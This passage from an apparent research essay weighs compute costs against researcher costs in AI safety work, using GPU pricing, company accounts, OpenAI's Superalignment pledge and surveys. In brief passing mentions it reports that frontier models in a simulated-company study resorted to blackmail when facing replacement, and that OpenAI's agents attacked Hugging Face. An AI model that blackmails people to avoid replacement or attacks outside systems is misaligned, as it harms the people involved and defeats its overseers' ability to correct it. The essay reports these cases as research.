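|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 11 GPUs | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| $300,000 | 17 GPUs | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| $600,000 | 34 GPUs | 27 | 23 | 17 |

The first row is close to an Anthropic fellow's stipend, and the second is a little below the $317,000 that Forethought budgets per staff member. The third is nearer to what a nonprofit might have to pay to hire someone away from an AI company. GPU prices depend on the chip, the provider and how long the customer commits, so the table is best used with an actual quote. A newer chip may cost more per hour but less per experiment. In that case, compute overtakes salary at fewer GPUs but after more experiments.

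At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a fellow's compute budget of $15,000 a month buys 6,000 GPU-hours, or about eight GPUs running continuously. A ninth GPU would bring compute spending level with the stipend. At the same price, Redwood's payments to DigitalOcean and Lambda would buy about 22 GPUs for a year, shared among all its employees and contractors.

Fourteen GPUs is a lot for one person to keep busy. A researcher might start a twelve-hour experiment on eight GPUs every working evening, then spend the next day reading the results and planning another. Over 250 working days, she would use 24,000 GPU-hours, which cost $60,000, a fifth of her $300,000 labor cost. Her compute would cost as much as her labor if she used 40 GPUs each night instead of eight.

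Researchers pass that point more easily when a single run lasts for weeks, or when a program launches hundreds of variations without waiting for someone to check each one. (AI research agents could also launch and read experiments, and a later section discusses their cost.) A group can also pass it by wasting compute. If it reserves 14 GPUs for a year and uses them 40 percent of the time, it pays for 14 but gets the work of five or six.

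### Three experiments on the scale

The following estimates assume that API use costs $10 per million tokens and GPU time costs $2.50 per hour. They compare each compute bill with the cost of a researcher's time, at $300,000 a year. They also assume that each GPU is an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-center chip, performing 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak.

| Experiment | Compute cost | Equivalent researcher time |
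|---|---|---|
| 10,000 short answers from a model through an API | $200 | 1.4 hours |
| 1,000 attempts at long tasks through an API | $10,000 | 9 working days |
| 100 fine-tuning runs on a small open model | $830 | 6 hours |
| 100 fine-tuning runs on a large open model | $73,000 | 3 months |
| A full set of sparse autoencoders for a small open model | $110,000 | 4.5 months |

In a basic API evaluation, a model answers 1,000 questions ten times each. At 2,000 tokens per answer, that is 20 million tokens. Redwood's OpenAI bill for 2024 would cover 750 such evaluations. Long tasks cost much more because the model takes many steps and rereads its earlier work at each one.

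Compute costs multiply when a study compares several models under several conditions. In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail. Asking 16 models for 10,000 short answers each costs $3,200 at the price above, and doing this for 50 versions of the scenario costs $160,000. One researcher could write those 50 versions in a few weeks, so compute would easily cost more than the researcher's salary for that time.

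Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A standard approximation puts the number of operations at

6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in the new data. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, this comes to 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 would need a little over three hours, at a cost of about $8. With 70 billion parameters and a billion tokens, the same formula gives 292 GPU-hours and $730.

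Either run is cheap on its own, but a fine-tuning study usually needs many of them. Anthropic's fellows found that a "teacher" model that favored owls could pass on that preference to a "student" model through lists of numbers containing no reference to owls. They reported that the effect survived rigorous filtering of the data and appeared only when teacher and student shared the same base model. Each part of that finding requires its own comparison. Testing ten traits on five teacher-student pairs, with and without filtering, would already take 100 runs.

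On the large model, those 100 runs would cost about as much as paying one researcher for three months, so if the study took her that long, compute would be about half the total. On the small model, it would be about 1 percent. These estimates leave out failed runs, which could easily double them, and the cost of generating data with the teacher. Even so, the choice of model affects compute's share far more than a 50-cent change in the price of a GPU-hour.

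### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down the activity inside a language model into simpler parts, called features. Thousands of the language model's internal numbers are active at once, and most mean nothing in particular to a person. The autoencoder learns to reproduce those numbers using a small number of features from a very large set. A good feature responds to something recognizable, such as a particular city or a mistake in computer code.

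To train an autoencoder, researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and collect its internal activity, then fit the autoencoder to that activity. Each autoencoder usually covers one place in the model, so studying every layer means repeating the second step many times. Looking for rarer features requires larger autoencoders and more text.

Google DeepMind said that Gemma Scope, its 2024 release of several hundred sparse autoencoders for open models, used about 15 percent of the compute that had gone into training Gemma 2 9B. Google trained that 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens, so 15 percent comes to about 6.5 × 10²² operations. On rented H100s, this would take 45,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to five GPUs running for a year, and cost about $110,000.

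Storage could cost more than the computation. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million gigabytes) of internal model activity to disk. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing it for one month would cost about $450,000. A smaller group could reduce its storage costs by discarding the data as it went and recomputing it when needed, though it would then spend more on GPUs.

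Finding every feature of a large model costs far more. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main commercial models. They thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They said that finding all of them in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had, but they were unsure whether this was the right goal.

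Training a model with 10²⁵ operations, an illustrative figure for a large commercial model, would cost about $17 million at the prices used here, enough to pay one researcher for 58 years. A complete search for features would cost even more, so compute would exceed salary in any group of ordinary size that attempted one.

Since then, researchers have made it easier to study a model's internal workings without paying for this kind of search. Google DeepMind spent a six-figure sum training Gemma Scope's autoencoders, which anyone can now download for free instead of training new ones. Anthropic's fellows have released tools for tracing some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and Anthropic says other researchers can now use them on supported models.

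In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes, which cost very little to train, at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

Finding every feature is still expensive, but these changes have made that goal less central to interpretability. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has recognized a harmful request can now try a probe for a few dollars before deciding whether to pay for anything larger.

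## Do safety teams inside AI companies face the same split?

The split is probably different inside AI companies, where compute likely costs more than the people who do the safety research. No company publishes its safety team's budget, so the evidence comes from company-wide accounts, one week of figures from Anthropic, and the history of a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### What whole companies spend

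At Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, compute costs more than everything else combined, including salaries, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures are firm because they come from stock-market filings. Epoch AI based its Anthropic figures, which it calls "somewhat speculative," on press reports of the company's projected revenue, losses and training costs, and could not separate staff costs from other expenses.

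Anthropic has since filed a prospectus to sell shares, so Epoch's estimate can be checked. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $7.3 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, close to Epoch's $6.8 billion. But Epoch's figure for total costs, $9.7 billion, was too low. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* gives revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, which imply costs of about $12.6 billion. Much of the difference may be pay, because Epoch started from a projected loss before depreciation, and companies often leave stock awards out of such projections too.

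| Company and period | Total costs | Compute | Compute as a share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $314 million | $180 million | 57 percent |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $312 million | $192 million | 62 percent |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI's estimate) | $9.7 billion | $6.8 billion | 70 percent |
| Anthropic, 2025 (prospectus) | $12.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 58 percent |
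| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $17.0 billion | $8.95 billion | 53 percent |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.5 billion | $9.9 billion | 56 percent |

The 2026 totals are also revenue plus operating loss. The first uses figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and the second uses figures from Sacra, an investor research company. Compute is still more than half of the total in every row, but its corrected share for 2025 is well below Epoch's figure.

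OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. This is only a rough guide to OpenAI's compute bill, because some of that money may have paid for other things and OpenAI has other suppliers.

Staff once made up a larger share of the cost of building a model. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of four models, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4. The estimates exclude the cost of serving customers. In 2025, staff accounted for 25 percent of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai, even though those figures include staff across the whole company, not just researchers.

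### From the company to its safety team

Compute's share of a safety team's costs could be quite different from its share of the whole company's, mainly because company accounts include the cost of training products and serving them to customers. A team that studies a finished model doesn't pay for either.

Removing those two costs makes less difference than one might expect. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced released models took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 22.6 percent of MiniMax's and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. The rest paid for things like small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Without serving and final training runs, compute would still be about 70 percent of compute and staff costs combined at both Chinese companies.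 (This is approximate, because the two sets of figures cover slightly different periods.)

Experiments inside AI companies are expensive, but most are presumably meant to improve products. A safety team might spend much less per person if it mostly queries existing models, or much more if it retrains them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the split of R&D spending between people, data, experiments and inference among the biggest unknowns about AI companies, and ask the companies to publish it.

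Anthropic proposed compute allocation as a public measure of AI progress in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter that included that week. Epoch estimates that R&D accounted for 60 percent of the company's compute in 2025. If that share still held, 6 percent of R&D compute would be roughly $355 million a quarter, or $1.4 billion a year.

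Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a safety employee costs $1 million a year, labor would match the compute bill only if 1,400 people, more than a quarter of the company, worked on safety. Even if R&D took only 30 percent of compute, matching the bill would take 700 people. Compute is therefore probably the larger cost, although one week may not be typical and "safety work" may cover much more than alignment research.

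OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, through hiring and researchers moving from other work. Without the starting number of workweeks or the team's compute, readers can't turn the increase into a budget.

Some of the compute that AI companies use for safety doesn't go to research. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to compute use, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. For every $100 million of compute that OpenAI monitors this way, it would need another $20 million. That is a cost of safety, but it doesn't fund experiments. A company that counted it as "safety compute" could report a large number while its researchers waited for GPUs.

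Better disclosure would require agreement on such boundaries. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job with its GPU-hours, user, model and purpose, then publish totals, so that limits on capability research can be verified. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be larger than all of Anthropic's reported safety work. The audits could then verify a large cut in capability research, but not a safety team's allocation.

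### The internal price of a GPU

Company safety teams usually get compute by allocation, so the price on a cloud provider's website may not reflect what it costs the company. If an hour on a GPU would otherwise have earned *v* dollars, and a replacement would cost *r* dollars at short notice, then giving that hour to safety costs the company whichever is smaller:

internal price = min(*v*, *r*)

Suppose the company pays $2.50 an hour for each GPU under a long contract, and each GPU earns $6 an hour from customers after other expenses. If the company can immediately rent another GPU for $2.50 an hour, an hour of the safety team's GPU use costs the company $2.50. If the only GPUs available at short notice rent for $4 an hour, that hour costs $4. If none are available, the company loses $6 of business. If the GPU would have sat idle overnight, the hour costs almost nothing.

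Anthropic seems to have spent 2026 in the expensive part of this range. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and internal use, and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. According to Sacra, Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than the GPUs it already had and made up about half of its compute spending for the quarter.

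Anthropic's revenue that quarter, which was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, also gives a rough upper estimate of *v*. If 40 percent of that spending went on serving customers, each dollar spent serving them brought in $4.30, and a GPU that cost $2.50 an hour brought in $10.75 an hour. The true value of one more GPU is lower, because revenue also has to pay for staff and because a company short of chips would drop its least valuable work first.

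The internal price changes the break-even point from the previous section. At $2.50 an hour, a researcher who costs $1 million a year would have to use 46 GPUs all year before compute became the larger cost. At $10.75 an hour, the researcher would need only 11.

The price of giving a safety team compute could also fall. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. The company warns investors that if its needs change, it could be left with infrastructure that doesn't suit them well. A safety team might then get plenty of spare compute at almost no extra cost to the company.

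Safety compute can also come from capability research instead of from serving customers, which would delay capability progress. Gan models a company that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent in serving customers. With the same diminishing returns as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, moving five percentage points from capability research to safety would double safety compute while slowing capability research by only about 5 percent. The model also assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so an 18-month period of rapid progress would end less than three weeks late.

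In Gan's model, once capability research uses more than 64 percent of total compute, taking compute from that research becomes the option in which customers give up less for the same reduction in the risk of catastrophe. According to its 2026 accounts, one frontier company devoted at least 73 percent of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers.

A company's executives may weigh delay against the cost of compute differently from the regulator in Gan's model. The regulator can accept a delay of up to a year, while a company in a close race might value three weeks' lead at far more than the chips cost to rent. The model also allocates only compute, so it doesn't show whether a safety team would do better with more researchers.

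### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was meant to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, when it had about 25 members.

The promise was ambiguous. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount at the 2023 level. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, even a full 20 percent share would have fallen to 10 percent of the company's total compute after one year and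 2.5 percent after three.

These interpretations differ by many millions of dollars per researcher. The next table illustrates the difference using a hypothetical 50,000 GPUs secured by OpenAI by July 2023, valued at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| Share of the 2023 compute | GPUs in use all year | Cost per year | Cost per member of a team of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 10,000 | $219 million | $8.8 million |
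| 5 percent | 2,500 | $55 million | $2.2 million |
| 2 percent | 1,000 | $22 million | $880,000 |
| 1 percent | 500 | $11 million | $440,000 |

The team seems to have ended up near the bottom of the table. Tech Brew, summarizing an investigation by The New Yorker, puts its share of compute at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Kahn's half-dozen sources said the team got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget and never received close to 20 percent. Researchers could also request "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests.

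Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike said much the same publicly when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." The sources disagreed mainly about timing. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who then returned. Another said the problem had existed from the beginning.

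A share of 1 to 2 percent doesn't strictly prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise could be read as leaving most of the compute until the fourth year. That is a weak defense, since OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, and the team could never have reached that year.

The team's access to compute depended on company politics as well as price. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. A team that depends on internal allocation can lose its compute when it loses an ally, while an outside group with a grant can rent GPUs whether or not anyone at the cloud company likes its research.

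Newer proposals still leave much of this open. For example, in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks AI companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach a certain score on an index of AI capabilities. ptd bases the 25 percent on the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety, which doesn't show how much compute safety researchers could use.

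### Short of compute, or short of people and ideas?

The refused requests at OpenAI support the view that company safety work is short of compute. A request for extra GPUs usually means someone has an experiment ready to run, so it is better evidence of a shortage than a general wish for more. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Some research agendas, such as the search for every feature of a large model with sparse autoencoders, could use almost any amount of compute.

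The case for people and ideas starts from the size of the team. With 10,000 GPUs, each of its 25 members would have had 400 to keep busy, when even 14 is a lot for someone who plans and reads every experiment by hand. Better ideas can also make expensive experiments unnecessary, as when Google DeepMind found that cheap probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. And in 2026, when OpenAI wanted more safety research after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it put more people on it. (It may have added compute too, but it reported only the workweeks.)

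In a survey, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. Taken literally, losing 30 percent of the compute would hurt about as much as losing 40 percent of the people, which makes compute slightly more valuable at the margin. But the survey covered research in general, and people's answers to hypothetical trades may not match what they would do.

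Compute is also scarce for teams that don't work on safety. When a company needs more chips than it has, every team is likely to have requests turned down, and capability researchers might have complained as loudly as Leike did. Knowing how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests would help show whether it treated safety work worse, but nobody has published those numbers.

Much of the disagreement is about how large the experiments need to be. In the 50,000-GPU example, 1 percent would have given each member of the Superalignment team 20 GPUs, enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens in about 15 hours. For experiments of that size, a shortage of ideas could easily have been a bigger problem than a shortage of compute. But an experiment that needed 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the illustrative training run in the previous section, would have occupied the team's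 500 GPUs for 58 days, or the 10,000 GPUs of the most generous reading for three days.

The Superalignment team was trying to control systems more capable than any that existed, so it had good reason to want experiments of the second kind. It was probably short of compute at 1 or 2 percent, but at 20 percent it would probably have been short of labor until it hired many more people.

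## Do researchers say they are short of people or of compute?

When surveyed about what holds back their work, more AI researchers name people than compute. The best evidence is a 2022 survey of AI research in general by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Surveys of AI safety groups have mostly covered which people the groups need, without offering compute as an answer.

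### The 2022 survey

CSET's survey list included authors at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, plus people in AI jobs in industry (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, *Resource Democratization*, 2024). Out of about 31,000 addresses, CSET got 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, so fewer than 2 percent of people took part. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry. If people who care about compute were more willing to answer, the results would exaggerate its importance.

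Respondents first rated how important different resources had been to their most significant project of the previous five years. Ninety percent rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. These ratings are weak evidence of a shortage, because every project needs skilled people and even teams that had no trouble hiring would rate talent highly.

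CSET asked respondents what they would spend money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. This question comes closer to measuring the value of the next dollar. Fifty-two percent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Hiring took up two of the answer options, which may have raised its share somewhat, but probably not enough to explain its lead of about 30 percentage points over compute.

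Respondents also reported that in the past two years they had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. They revised projects most often for lack of data, and less often, about equally, for lack of compute and lack of researchers.

Still, 76 percent of respondents had revised a project at least "sometimes" because of insufficient compute, though 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason. Teams can often work around a shortage of GPUs by switching to a smaller model, but they can't start a project without someone to run it.

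The preference for people was weaker when the help would come from the government. Respondents could choose several kinds of support, and 325 chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers want flexibility and may not have vetted the staff a government would send.

### Academics, companies and heavy users

Academics had spent less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but reported about as many GPU-hours. They may have done less computation in those hours, because their chips may have been slower. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a survey of academic computing resources, lists an RTX 3090 desktop GPU at 70 trillion operations a second and an A100 data-center GPU at 310 trillion, more than four times as many.

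Academics were also more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade.

Respondents' answers depended more on how much compute they already used than on where they worked. Heavy users were more worried about future access and changed their plans more often for lack of compute. They also chose compute more often as their top budget priority, according to CSET's summary. Academics who used a lot of compute were the most worried group. The overall preference for hiring therefore combines answers from people with very different needs, and a sample with more heavy users would probably have ranked compute higher.

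CSET sent most of its survey invitations in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is a good reason to treat the results as a record of that period. Among the respondents, 143 worked on language, compared with 151 in computer vision and 72 in robotics. Micah Musser, the report's lead author, later wrote in *The Hill* that policymakers should consider the whole AI field and not just a few "important but anomalous language models."

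Those models are now the main subject of empirical alignment research. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, it would have grown about a thousandfold between June 2022 and October 2026. Most safety researchers don't train such models themselves, but larger models also cost more to retrain or test.

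### What safety groups say they lack

Justen, Base and Li surveyed AI safety experts in 2023 for the Meta Coordination Forum, an effective altruism event. They sent the survey to 54 experts, and 19 replied. Eight did technical work, eight did governance work, and three did both. The survey asked which talent AI safety was "most bottlenecked by," a wording that presupposes a shortage of people. Respondents most wanted more information security experts, followed by machine learning or computer science academics and promising PhD students. Many also asked for more senior people.

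A sample of 19 can show that some well-informed people held a view, but not how common it was. If 10 of the 19 had agreed on something, the total among the original 54 could be anywhere from 10 to 45, because 35 people didn't reply. Even if the 19 had been a random sample of a large field, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 30 to 75 percent.

The sample was not random, either. Justen and colleagues describe the results as the views of experts well known to experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and say respondents filled in the survey quickly.

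Later hiring data support the answer about information security, at least for AI companies. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) found that 49 percent of AI company postings on one job board between March 2023 and March 2026 called for information security skills.

The 2023 survey also included open questions about what was going badly and why projects were failing, which gave respondents one chance to bring up compute. The published summary mentions too much funding, too little time and a lack of workable plans, but no shortage of compute. This is only weak evidence that compute was plentiful, because more than half the respondents did governance work and the summary may leave things out.

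No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked safety researchers to choose between more people and more compute. OpenAI's survey about giving up compute or headcount comes close, but it was not specific to safety.

The recent safety surveys are about hiring. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), the 38 leaders who responded had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also reports that hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently.

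Junior researchers are much easier to find. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, although many programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. According to MATS Research, a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls. A group can therefore be short of people while turning most applicants away, and money for junior salaries would not fix the shortage.

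These sources barely mention compute. MATS Research mentions computing clusters only as places where trainees could practice working on large codebases, and Zurek's review of about three years of writing on hiring doesn't discuss compute as a constraint. Job postings may show that a group needs researchers, but they don't show whether it needs compute, because a group that needs GPUs rents them or goes without.

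A few other surveys address the question only indirectly. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and ethics researchers rated lack of time as the most serious resource barrier to research with human participants, ahead of funding and access to participants. *Expert Survey* (2025) suggests that scarce talent and limited access to advanced models may both hold back research on AI reliability and security, but does not compare the two.

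A comment on another survey, *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, implies that respondents valued 13 more technical AI academics about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or about $620,000 per academic. The grantmaker could spend that money on salaries or GPUs, so the comparison doesn't show whether respondents thought people or compute was scarcer.

### The shortage people notice

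People tend to name the shortage they run into. A manager who interviews candidates will probably say the field lacks talent, while a researcher waiting for a GPU will ask for compute. Most recent safety surveys questioned managers and leaders, which skews the answers toward a shortage of people.

A survey's questions can skew its results further. Gelles and colleagues describe a 2019 survey in which most experts expected unlimited compute to speed up AI progress by at least 50 percent, but which had no comparable question about talent. The safety hiring surveys have questions about talent but no comparable ones about compute, so it is unsurprising that they found a need for people.

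Researchers can also mistake a compute problem for a labor problem. According to the forum post *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, groups outside industry spent many researcher-hours managing small servers. Someone in that position might tell a survey that she has no time, when access to a well-run cluster would free more of her time than an assistant would. (A later section offers managers a three-question test for telling these problems apart.)

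A commenter on the same post described people who could not use free Google chips worth more than $50,000 a month because they couldn't pay for the accompanying cloud services, which cost less than $500 a month. The post asked alignment researchers to fill in a form about how much extra compute would help them, but it includes no results.

### Researchers who work around the shortage

People without much compute also choose projects that don't need it. In the AIhub interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita call this the key to their findings. Academics had already settled into subfields and projects they could manage with what they had, so they worried less about compute than policymakers expected. One survey respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things."

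The hardware available to academics makes this choice easy to understand. The typical academic in *$100K or 100 Days* could use four GPUs for days at a time, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that 85 percent had no cloud budget. Four A100s running at 40 percent of their peak would take just under three hours to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, as in the earlier example, so 100 runs would take 11 days. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take almost ten days per run, even if the model fit in the GPUs' memory, and 100 runs would take 2.7 years.

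Survey questions about whether researchers have abandoned projects for lack of compute can understate how scarce compute was when those researchers chose their topics. An academic with limited compute may sensibly choose a project that needs only a small model. She can then truthfully answer no, because she never started the larger project.

Even so, she might not do better work with more GPUs. The respondent who avoided compute-heavy projects added that there were "several lifetimes worth" of other projects to do. If those are just as valuable, the field lost nothing by his choice. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* reports that 6.5 percent of sampled safety research depended on frontier models in 2023, and 1.9 percent in 2025. That could mean that safety research seldom needs such models, or that researchers choose questions they have the resources to study.

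Groups also adapt to a shortage of people. A group that can't find a senior engineer may write papers that two people can finish instead of building a large system, so surveys can understate the need for labor too. The effect is probably stronger for compute, because a group without a cluster can still do many kinds of research, all of which need researchers.

### Researchers who leave

Some researchers who need a lot of compute leave for companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many feel they have to join industry to work on state-of-the-art models. Surveys of universities and nonprofits then miss the people who had the strongest need for compute. CSET found that most academics would not treat compute as a major reason to leave, though heavy users gave it more weight. That result excludes academics who had already left.

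Moving to a company doesn't always solve a researcher's compute shortage. Transformer notes that some company employees report having little more access than academics do, and OpenAI's Superalignment team complained of a shortage even though OpenAI is one of the best-supplied companies in the world.

Departures also make it harder to interpret the similar levels of concern in academia and industry. If researchers who need large experiments move to companies and the rest stay at universities, both groups could be equally satisfied with their compute even if companies had far more of it.

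Published papers have a similar limitation. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found no strong correlation between computing resources and whether research on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses) came from academia or industry. But a count of published papers would leave out academics who gave up on studying these models because they lacked GPUs.

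An invented example shows how much these choices could change a survey's result. Suppose 100 safety researchers work outside companies, and 40 of them have ideas that need a lot of compute. Of those 40, 15 join companies, 15 switch to topics that need less compute and stop thinking about GPUs, and 10 keep pursuing their ideas without enough compute. A survey of the remaining 85 researchers finds only 10 who say they are short of compute. If 30 say they are short of colleagues, that shortage will look three times as common as a shortage of compute, even though 25 of the 85 have ideas they could pursue with more GPUs.

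If all 85 were offered compute, the 15 who switched might still not return to their old ideas. Gelles and colleagues warn that the heaviest users of compute may be the most eager for more. In that case, most of the new compute would go to the 10 who had said they were short of it.

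## Can compute replace researchers, or does each need the other?

Compute and researchers can partly replace each other, but nobody has measured how much they can do so in alignment research. An engineer who halves the length of every run doubles the number of runs a lab can do, as a second cluster would. A researcher with spare GPUs can try fifty settings overnight instead of working out which one is best. But researchers still have to decide which questions to ask, and they need compute to test claims about how models behave.

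Economists describe trade-offs like these with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields.

### A formula for research output

A common choice is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It gives a group's research output relative to today's:

Y/Y₀ = [(1 − θ)(L/L₀)^ρ + θ(C/C₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- *Y* is research output, and the subscript 0 marks today's amount of anything.
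- *L* is researcher time and *C* is compute. Both are quantities, such as person-years and GPU-hours, rather than dollars.
- θ is the compute share, so a group that spends 5 percent of its budget on compute has θ = 0.05.
- ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

If GPU time becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to salaries, a group that wants the same output at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to labor by about σ percent. At σ = 0 the ratio never changes, because the inputs are like trucks and drivers, and an extra truck without a driver is useless. Below 1 they are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. At exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it turns into a simpler one, known as Cobb-Douglas:

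Y/Y₀ = (L/L₀)^(1 − θ) × (C/C₀)^θ

Compute makes up 47 percent of the combined cost of an Anthropic fellow's compute and stipend. If a group starts with that share and the price of GPU time halves while salaries stay the same, compute's share of its spending after it adjusts will be 39 percent if σ is 0.5, 47 percent if σ is 1, and 64 percent if σ is 2. The group uses more compute in every case, but it spends a larger share on compute only if σ is above 1.

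### Why a large labor share is no argument for hiring

Suppose a group spends $1 million a year, 5 percent of it on compute. One percent more compute costs $500 and, by the formula, raises output by 0.05 percent. One percent more researcher time costs $9,500 and raises output by 0.95 percent. Either way, $1,000 buys 0.1 percent more output, even though the group spends 19 times as much on labor as on compute.

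The two come out equal because θ does two jobs in the formula. It is compute's share of the budget, and it is also compute's elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1 percent. In a badly run group those numbers could be far apart, but a well-run group would bring them together. If its last $1,000 of compute added 0.2 percent to output and its last $1,000 of salary added only 0.1 percent, it could move $1,000 from salaries to compute and come out ahead. Each such move makes the next unit of compute less valuable and the next hour of labor more so, until there is nothing left to gain:

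(∂Y/∂L)/w = (∂Y/∂C)/r

Here *w* is the price of a unit of researcher time and *r* the price of a unit of compute. Each side is the extra output from one more dollar. Call that amount *m*, so that one more unit of labor adds *mw* and one more unit of compute adds *mr*. If doubling both inputs doubles output, then total output is each input times what one more unit of it adds, summed:

Y = L × mw + C × mr = m(wL + rC)

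One percent more compute raises Y by 0.01 × C × mr, or rC/(wL + rC) percent. That fraction is compute's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues use this result to turn spending data into elasticities.

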